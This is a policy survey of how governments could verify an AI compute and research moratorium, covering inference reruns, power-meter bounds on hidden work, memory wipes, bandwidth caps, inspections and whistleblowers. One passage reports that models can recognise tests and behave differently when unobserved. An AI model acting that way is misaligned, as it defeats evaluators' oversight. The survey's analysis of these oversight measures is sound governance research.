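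Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, on ordinary processors. In a test on one block of Qwen3-4B, a small four-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check work without owning the same type of chip. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 replies a day from a much larger model would need the raw computing power of about three server processors, and that checking 32,000 very long replies a day would need about 275. Imitating the rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten.

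This is the strongest laboratory result for any of the methods here, and it runs on existing hardware. It has been harder to extend to the largest models, most of which use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only some of their parameters for each word. The program does not yet cover that design, although repeated runs of several such models did match. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips but expects the approach to work on others. An agreement with China would need it to work on Huawei's chips.

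Cankaya did not test training, which can involve more additions whose order varies from run to run. Developers can choose routines with a fixed order, and Cankaya notes that leading laboratories already prefer them. *OVIG* (2026), by contrast, treats exact repetition as difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training. Its method for checking a customer's outsourced training compares gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model) and accepts differences within a range observed in honest runs. The drawback is this margin of tolerance, since earlier checks with loose margins proved vulnerable.

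*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise in which the provider records the model's state at the boundaries between blocks of layers and gives the customer hashes of those records. The customer can later pick any block and any stretch of training, and a protected processor reruns only that part. The system is meant for commercial customers who doubt a supplier, which is a much easier case than a government that doubts a rival.

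The gap in training checks matters less under a moratorium, because most of the permitted work at declared sites would be inference. For inference, a matching rerun shows that the declared model produced the declared output. The gap would mainly affect approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would already review the code for those runs beforehand under the draft agreement.

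Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the evaluation environment. They show that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing anything about its private inputs. They are still slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That may be fast enough if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a chip's exact rounding.

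### Looking for work that nobody declared

Reruns can confirm the jobs on the operator's list, but they cannot show that the list is complete. Compute accounting is meant to check for missing jobs. Baker and colleagues describe a version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* in which the verifier reruns parts of the declared jobs and uses power meters or other sensors to estimate the total work that those jobs must account for.

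*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter is good enough for checking what a data centre computes, by measuring how much energy an Nvidia A100 uses for each operation. The energy varied from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, it varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The same energy reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

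The researchers turned this uncertainty into an upper limit on hidden work:

hidden work ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The lowest energy they found for an added operation was 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty in idle power was 41.2 watts, which is about 0.26 of the power the chip would need to do such operations at its rated 16-bit speed. If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, the limit is

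0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the whole period using the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs simpler arithmetic twice as fast. This limit is deliberately cautious because it combines the least favourable values, which might not all occur together. When the researchers built a real schedule to test it, they hid at least 41%.

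If the verifier can also rerun the declared work at the settings observed on site, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9%. That would still be too high for a large site. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, it would equal the full rated speed of 590 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days.

Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and read their energy use from a built-in counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. An inspector would use an external meter, and many chips would share the power supply. The results also suggest an advantage of the draft agreement's fallback, which is to switch chips off. An idle A100 drew between about 63 and 96 watts, a range that could conceal some work. A chip without power can do no work, so any reading above zero would need an explanation.

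Other researchers have tried to identify the type of work rather than its amount. When the operator cooperates, power, magnetic signals and memory traffic can reveal a good deal about the work, even a model's architecture. Workload classifiers could run on existing hardware, but Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the classifiers were less accurate on disguised workloads. Some classifiers use counters on the chip itself, which the operator controls, so trusting their readings would require tamper-resistant hardware and monitoring software that do not yet exist.

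### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to store its progress somewhere, so a verifier could require the operator to erase everything periodically and prove it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the firm's first tests of this idea. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the operator's machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations within a short time limit. A machine that had kept something else in those locations would not have time to recalculate the missing data.

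Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor could do about 40,900 of the calculations needed to recover a missing value. The firm arranged the data so that recovering one would take at least 65,536 calculations, too many to finish within the limit. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the method erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. The engineers then measured how fast the calculations ran on a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

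Scaling up those measurements, Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes without its disks, or about 3% of a machine's time if done daily. With the disks, it could take more than 24 hours. A test drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 once its fast section was full. Wiping the disks every day would leave no time for work, so Amodo is considering data centres that keep storage away from the chips.

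These are early figures. Amodo corrected its first version, which had left out part of the security requirement, and had not yet calculated how long the questioning would take. The software that does the wiping must also occupy a small part of the memory, which the firm thinks it can keep below one gigabyte.

### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

A verifier could instead try to make large-scale training impractical, which requires less knowledge of what the chips are doing. Large data centres usually have a very fast internal network that chips use to share their progress during training, and a slower one for requests and replies. Inspectors could disconnect the fast network between groups of chips and cap the speed of the slower one.

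A cap of 10 megabytes per second for each rack would almost stop ordinary training but leave enough bandwidth for generating text. A rack that generates 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs only 0.4 megabytes per second. An uncompressed update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a million megabytes and would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training shares an update every few seconds.

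A bandwidth cap can work on existing hardware with minor changes, but it is vulnerable to training methods that need less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained with updates that were compressed 146-fold and shared only once every 30 steps. If that worked equally well for a trillion-parameter model, and each step took ten seconds, the cap would slow training by a factor of about ten. That is a large slowdown, but a patient state might accept it. Nobody has published a test at that size, and Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of chips, so the real slowdown could be much greater. The cap would also hinder permitted services that handle video, which needs far more bandwidth than text.

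Bandwidth limits and memory wipes should work better together. After each wipe, the operator could reload only approved models, so a hidden run would lose everything except the data it had already sent elsewhere over the slow link.

### Trusted execution environments and add-on processors

Some of these functions could move onto the chip. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. Ideally, an operator could use one to show, without revealing the model or the data, that a training run stayed below a compute limit. Baker and colleagues examine six approaches and think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

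Published estimates of readiness depend on the task. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates using a TEE to confirm which model produced an answer as a near-term prospect. Cloud providers already have the underlying technology, and companies could adapt it if a regulator required this within two to three years. But Google's and Amazon's main services for running models did not offer such confirmation to customers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a feature. The outlook is worse for detailed checks of a workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Heim and colleagues' judgement that this is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though the technology is getting closer.

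Those estimates mostly concern a regulator and companies under its authority. Between rival states, the chip's manufacturer is a problem because it could control the keys that sign the chip's statements. China would then have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign intelligence agencies, or even their own, and so leaves TEEs out of the core design. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in existing TEEs.

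Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are meant to avoid relying on the chip's maker. Engineers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor of open design, which would monitor the data going in and out and certify that the chip had followed the agreed rules. Both states would examine the second processor before using it. Baker and colleagues count FlexHEGs as a kind of network tap. They think some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Scher and Thiergart expected a sealed enclosure of this general kind to take two to three years.

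The disagreement over FlexHEGs is mainly about whether two rivals could ever vet the same processor. Baker and colleagues treat this as a research problem and want a way to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design. Cankaya recommends that the field give such work much lower priority because it is so hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden flaw. If Cankaya is right, FlexHEGs could still help a government supervise its own companies, but they would be much less useful for an agreement between rivals.

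### Two assessments from July 2025 and the pilots since

Two large reports published in July 2025 try to judge the methods as a whole. Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (features on the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified and conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance. But they expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The human layers could start sooner, although it is unclear how well they would work.

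In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified if states adopted them immediately, but could be after five years of serious effort. One route would be to install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had verified, where computers could examine secret material without revealing it. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

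Despite their different tones, both reports say that the technical methods were not ready in 2025 and that success depends on investment. They share an author, Miles Brundage, so they are not fully independent. They differ more in scope. Baker and colleagues consider operations that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate in the first worked example, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times the limit in MIRI's draft. A system could therefore meet all their requirements and still miss runs that the draft prohibits. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, so their plan has to cover small data centres too. That makes their conclusion more relevant to a moratorium, but also more demanding.

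The five years would begin only with a serious effort, and builders have since described only small projects. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, describes a pilot system for rerunning work on one rack of H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical test that can recognise a matching answer despite small rounding differences. The pilot should show whether the parts work together on real equipment.

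Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and is to publish its results, including failures. Of all the projects, this one comes closest to imitating a hostile state, although a state could also practise in secret on its own copy of the equipment. Amodo Design gives no results yet for either project.

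## Policy studies of monitoring AI research

Even if inspectors found every large cluster and knew what each one was computing, researchers could still weaken the agreement by finding better training methods. If these kept cutting the compute needed about threefold a year, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when a moratorium began would take only 10^22 FLOP a little over four years later, and the draft agreement does not monitor training runs that small. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the current rate at perhaps tenfold a year or more in a 2026 report on automated AI research. At tenfold a year, the same reduction would take two years.

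Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Someone might also find a quite different approach to AI that doesn't need large clusters. They say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no way to halt progress without doing so.

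### How little hardware new methods have needed

A cap on compute should slow research somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. To estimate how much, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was. The table gives five examples, with hardware speed converted at Barnett's rate of about 1,000 trillion operations per second for an H100.

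| Improvement | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values in the model within a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Does a central calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
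| ZeRO | Divides the training of one model among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements, as would a cap on total compute at around 10^21 FLOP, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, so researchers could have developed at least half of these improvements on clusters that no inspector would visit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, all the experiments in the original transformer paper would take about 42 minutes.

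Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could confirm them with short tests, although some tests needed many chips at once.

These figures understate the compute researchers used, because Barnett could count only published experiments, not failed attempts, later tests on larger models or the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a tight cap would then slow research more than it would now. The study covers only pre-training, not the post-training methods behind recent reasoning models.

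Many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, according to Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google engineers whom Scher cites. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several important improvements depends on the scale of training. A covert group with eight chips might therefore have plenty of ideas without knowing which would work in a frontier model. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of compute slows those companies' research.

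### Watching people instead of chips

A new training method may be hard to detect because it can be a few lines of code, or an idea that someone has not yet written down. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. It argued that the American government would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would have no easy way to list which ones should. The commentary underrated how well governments can find large clusters, but its objection is hard to answer for an experiment on eight chips.

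Monitoring is easier because few people can do this kind of research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that inspectors would need to follow thousands to tens of thousands of people. This assumes that people still do most of the research, which Scher and colleagues don't expect to last.

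A legal ban would shrink the group further. Most researchers and companies obey the law, and investors would leave a field in which the penalties might include prison. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. For 5,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500, which is still about the size of the group that Scher and colleagues consider critical today. The guess applies better to companies and universities than to a covert state project, whose staff would have their government's approval.

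### Scher's catalogue of mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 paper is the fullest study of how governments could verify compliance with a research ban. It uses MIRI's draft agreement as a framework but leaves open exactly which research to prohibit. Scher listed mechanisms drawn from precedents, related fields and the way AI research works, and dropped the least promising. The paper groups the remaining 28 by target and ranks the mechanisms within each group by priority.

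| Target | Mechanisms, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; leaders' emphasis on compliance*; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; employee-monitoring software; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance review of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers*; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI capability; controlled workplaces |
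| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring of chips for prohibited experiments; limits on which models chips may run |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research*; preventing its spread*; protecting existing algorithms and data* |

An asterisk marks a measure that discourages violations without detecting them.

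The order within each group comes from weighing drawbacks, such as lost privacy and the need for further engineering, against likely effectiveness. Scher calls this assessment informal, and it involved no experiments or numerical scores, so it is best read as a specialist's judgement about where to start.

Of these mechanisms, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably do most to uncover covert projects. At declared organisations, Scher puts most weight on automated review of code and of what models are doing, which a later section covers. Checking training runs for new methods might also stop a covert project from using declared chips. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements fairly easily, while most checks on chip use need more research.

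### Whistleblowers

The closest model for rewarding whistleblowers is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The programme offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected with their help and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites $600 million in payouts for 2023 alone.

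The draft agreement instead concentrates on protecting whistleblowers. States would have to offer them and their families asylum, prohibit retaliation, and treat any contract that forbids whistleblowing as void. Governments took similar steps during and after the Cold War. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, don't protect informants from their own governments. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards as an option but warn that a government might see them as paying its citizens to defect.

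The financial precedent falls short here because someone who reports a bank can rely on the state for protection, whereas someone who reports a covert state project is accusing the state itself. Baker and colleagues expect that such a state might try to block or alter messages as well as punish the sender. They suggest that every employee should spend the same length of time with inspectors, so that a long conversation doesn't reveal who reported something. Employees may also know too little to recognise a violation, but inspectors could ask them to check the parts of their employer's declarations that they know about.

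Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible, and think both could be ready in under a year. Their rating describes how easily governments could set these up, and nobody has good evidence on how many violations they would reveal. A secret project with thirty carefully chosen staff has far fewer potential informants than a company with thousands.

National law provides only some of the whistleblower protection a treaty would need. California's SB-53 protects AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, according to IFP, and a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025. Both concern domestic reporting, but under a treaty, states would need to protect people who reported to foreigners.

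### Interviews and employment checks

Inspectors would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and nuclear inspectors can question operators when they look for undeclared material.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would carry out the interviews, and the researcher's own government could observe to prevent misconduct. This might protect the researcher from bullying, but it would also make it harder for the researcher to speak freely about that government. Scher and Thiergart want neutral conditions and guarantees of safety, but the guarantees would help only if the researcher believed them.

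Scher also lists lie detection but gives it low priority. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further.

States could also track where researchers work. In 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. A moratorium would put many AI researchers out of work, and good job offers might keep some of them away from covert projects more effectively than threats. The authorities would also know where the researchers who accepted were working.

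### Resident auditors and challenge inspections

The draft proposes placing auditors from the United States and China in selected organisations, such as former AI developers and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. This would be similar to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of keeping full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, which began in 1978.

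Missile treaties set a precedent for hosting a rival's inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty did not let the inspectors into the factories, but they hardly needed to go in, because a missile has to leave through a gate. AI auditors would have to work inside the building and understand what they saw there, because a training method can leave in an email or in someone's head.

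People with that understanding are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. A moratorium might narrow the gap by ending many of the higher-paid jobs. The rules would still need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work.

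Auditors can watch only places the verifier knows about. For suspected sites, the draft adds challenge inspections, in which a state must open a site within 24 hours of a formal request. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the team, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

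The model is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections at any facility and gives the host no right to refuse. No state has ever requested such an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states tend not to make formal challenges when the suspected violator has a powerful ally, and they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. The problem may be worse under the draft, which requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher suggests instead that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants.

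### Records, research plans and publications

Research usually produces written records, since people need notes to keep track of their ideas and experiments. High-risk organisations could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and show inspectors any they ask for. Chemical weapons inspectors already have access to facility records. An organisation could also make a cryptographic commitment to its code to prevent later changes. Scher considers record-keeping easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence, because an organisation might never write down the work that matters.

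Signed statements are even cheaper. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to personally certify their financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. An AI organisation could similarly have five or more employees from different divisions periodically declare that no restricted research is taking place. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. It might work better at an ordinary company, where one reluctant signatory could expose a violation.

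Inspectors could also review research plans before the work began, as ethics boards do for studies on people. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, since a determined violator wouldn't register the real plan. But anyone caught doing unregistered research could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. The reviews would be difficult because nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to.

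Review before publication has older precedents. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. A 1951 law also lets the government impose secrecy on patent applications, and officials have used that law for hundreds of inventions related to cryptography. Courts have not settled whether the nuclear rule violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. For AI, review before publication could stop a harmful method from spreading, but it gives little information about research that its authors never meant to publish.

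If these checks missed a violation, its effects might still show up in the models. Under a moratorium that froze both compute and methods, a marked improvement in a model would suggest that somebody had broken a rule. Inspectors would need good access to the models to test for this. Outside testers now often share a single connection with usage limits, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), although a treaty could require better access. Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that evaluators have to guess how such a model would behave when nobody was watching. Scher would treat a surprising test result only as a reason to investigate.

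### Reviewing training for unfamiliar methods

Scher recommends that inspectors examining the code for a proposed training run also check whether it uses a relevant method that was unknown when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for the same purpose.

Inspecting code at declared sites could limit what a covert project gains from its research. A hidden team with 100 H100-equivalents might discover a better way to train models. Performing 10^24 FLOP would take about 117 days on its own chips, but less than three hours at a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. To use the declared site, the team would have to show inspectors its code. They could reject the run and ask where the new method came from, and the team could then use its discovery only on its hidden chips.

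The review depends on knowing which methods are old. Leading companies have many methods they never published, so inspectors would need either a confidential record of those methods or a rule allowing only methods on an approved list. Reviewers would also have to judge whether a new technique, such as one for medical images, could help a general-purpose model. Improvements can come from better training data as well as better code. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but Scher thinks these techniques need more work before inspectors could use them.

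However well it worked, this review would miss a method that someone developed and used entirely in a secret data centre. This matters less if the data centre is small, so the review's value depends partly on the search for hidden chips.

### Limits on which models may run

Once a model can do AI research, running it becomes a way to break the ban. Companies already use automated classifiers to look for prohibited requests, and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that the monitoring covered everything would be much harder. A simpler rule would let declared chips run only certain models.

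An agreement could ban particular models, approve particular models, or set a maximum size. Scher leans towards a list of approved models because evaluators cannot at present prove that a model lacks an ability. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or further training.

Developers could try to make a model eligible by filtering its training data, removing its knowledge of AI research afterwards, or training it to refuse such work. Scher finds that all three methods have significant robustness problems but might still help. For new models, an agreement could also require that no more than 5% of the training data be computer code and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of AI research. Scher's numbers are only illustrative. A model trained on so little code would presumably be much less useful to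 programmers.

The chips would then have to prove which model they were running. The nearest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record of preventing copying. The re-running methods described earlier could provide better evidence for declared sites, but the rule would still not reach undeclared ones. Inference also needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be highly confident that nobody was using AI for restricted research.

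A state would need a copy of a capable model to run it in secret, so Scher also recommends tighter security at AI companies. This might delay a covert project, but Scher doubts that corporate security would keep out a well-resourced state. Some capable models are already available for anyone to download.

### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim for human inspectors. The guest commentary, published a week after AI company employees called for tools to pace AI development, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and see almost everything.

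Inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. They would also sit beside staff, question them and examine the hardware in person. The commentary compares their access to that of a company's chief information security officer, except that they could not operate anything. It claims that much of the necessary monitoring already exists, since companies log their experiments and, in most cases, record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could read through these records and pass suspicious items to the inspectors.

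With that much access, inspectors could enforce fairly detailed rules. To restrict AI systems that develop other AI systems, they would first check whether the jobs using the most compute were research into new capabilities. They could also limit how long AI agents worked without supervision. For post-training, they would examine the data and measure how much a model had improved, permitting work on medicine or safety while blocking broader gains. The commentary concludes that none of this requires "a single new invention" and that such inspections could support many years of delay.

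This is plausible for known companies. A large unapproved training run would involve many employees and leave traces in several sets of records, and all of that would be difficult to hide from people in the same office. But the proposal is untested, and its claims about small research projects seem less well founded than its claims about large training runs, because a researcher can work out an idea without submitting a job to a cluster.

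Hidden projects are a much bigger problem for the claim. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest part of verifying a research ban, because a state could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. To address this, AI Frontiers proposes counting chips. Auditors would obtain production and sales records from the main suppliers, subtract the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

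That would make a very large secret project risky, but the public inventories described earlier do not account for roughly a million chips. Even with private records, a government's count would have to be extremely accurate to rule out hidden groups of about eight chips, which were enough for half of Barnett's 36 improvements. Supplier audits are therefore better evidence against large-scale hidden training than against hidden research.

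Readers raised a related objection in the LessWrong comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. One argued that a classified site would be neither visible nor open to inspectors, and that national security officials would resist giving up an advantage. Someone replied in defence of the proposal, comparing it with nuclear enrichment. Enrichment plants are hard to hide, and if a state refuses access to one, others can apply pressure or even destroy the plant without knowing exactly what happens inside. But this method of enforcement works only after somebody has found the site. The comparison fits a data centre that draws 100 MW much better than a few racks in an office building.

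### The secrets that states would give up

Whole-lab inspection avoids much of the engineering described in the previous section because it does not keep a company's secrets from inspectors. An inspector who can read a company's code and messages will learn a great deal about how to build a frontier model.

AI Frontiers argues that these secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss discoveries in internal chat channels that many colleagues can read. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or tamper with hardware before it arrives. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up, and official inspections would change less than they appear to.

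In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood described a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations. These companies clearly find it hard to keep their models' abilities to themselves. But distillation copies what a model can do and reveals much less about how its developer trained it, which is what inspectors would see. The companies are also trying to stop the copying, so they probably still care about losing more.

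These secrets are worth less during a moratorium, since nobody may use a better training method in a large run. But if the agreement collapsed, both sides would resume with whatever they had learned, and the side that had been ahead would have lost more. Whole-lab inspection also conflicts with Scher's advice to keep existing algorithms and data from spreading, because it would pass many of them to a second government. Scher expects, however, that determined states may steal some of them anyway.

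The reply about leaks also applies mainly to companies. Military and intelligence data centres hold secrets unrelated to AI, and their owners would be much less willing to admit a rival's staff. The draft agreement allows these sites to use more automated checks with less physical access. That concession may be politically necessary, but it requires the technology that whole-lab inspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

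### Are present methods enough to begin?

IFP finds that verification technology is immature and that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. But it also says governments that want a reliable agreement today could probably have one if they accepted large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP and AI Frontiers therefore agree that intrusive methods exist, and disagree mostly about whether governments would accept them and what governments would lose by doing so.

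IFP wants narrow limits on the most dangerous research while other AI work continues or even speeds up. That requires tools that can tell similar activities apart, and IFP fears that without them a plan to pace AI would turn into a pause. Supporters of a moratorium want a pause, so they can use blunter methods, such as switching off chips whose work nobody can verify. They could start with less technology, but they would be asking governments to give up much more.

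*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and European authors, is more cautious. It treats human oversight, technical proof and checks built into infrastructure as complementary mechanisms that differ in maturity. It argues that finding arrangements the US and China could both accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

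Inspectors could probably begin work at known AI companies within months if both governments agreed, since they would mainly need access, qualified people and legal protection for those who talk. They could not soon give either government much assurance that the other had no small covert projects. IFP expects intelligence agencies to provide much of that assurance if an agreement comes before verification technology is ready, as they have done for nuclear treaties. Scher is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify.

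## Models of how long a restriction can be verified

A limit on compute that is easy to verify in the first year of a moratorium can be of little use by the tenth, even if every state complies. Developers find methods that need less compute, chip designers get more computation out of each watt, and AI systems do more of the research. The sensors and secret keys that inspectors rely on also age, while the tools for defeating them improve. How long states could rely on counting chips and inspecting data centres depends on how fast these changes happen.

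### A fixed threshold over time

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by the same factor each year, then

years = ln(total reduction) ÷ ln(annual reduction).

At the threefold annual rate, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP takes ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years. By then ten chips could do in 29 days what took 1,000 chips in the first worked example, and the draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 chips without declaring them. If the moratorium slowed progress to a quarter of that pace, so that each threefold gain took four years, the hundredfold reduction would take about 17 years. The table gives the times for other rates.

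| Annual reduction before the moratorium | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, same pace | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin, and the same formula gives how long the margin would last. If a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods known on the first day, the margin would be a thousandfold. It would last 6.3 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about 25 years at a quarter of that pace. The actual duration can't be predicted because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

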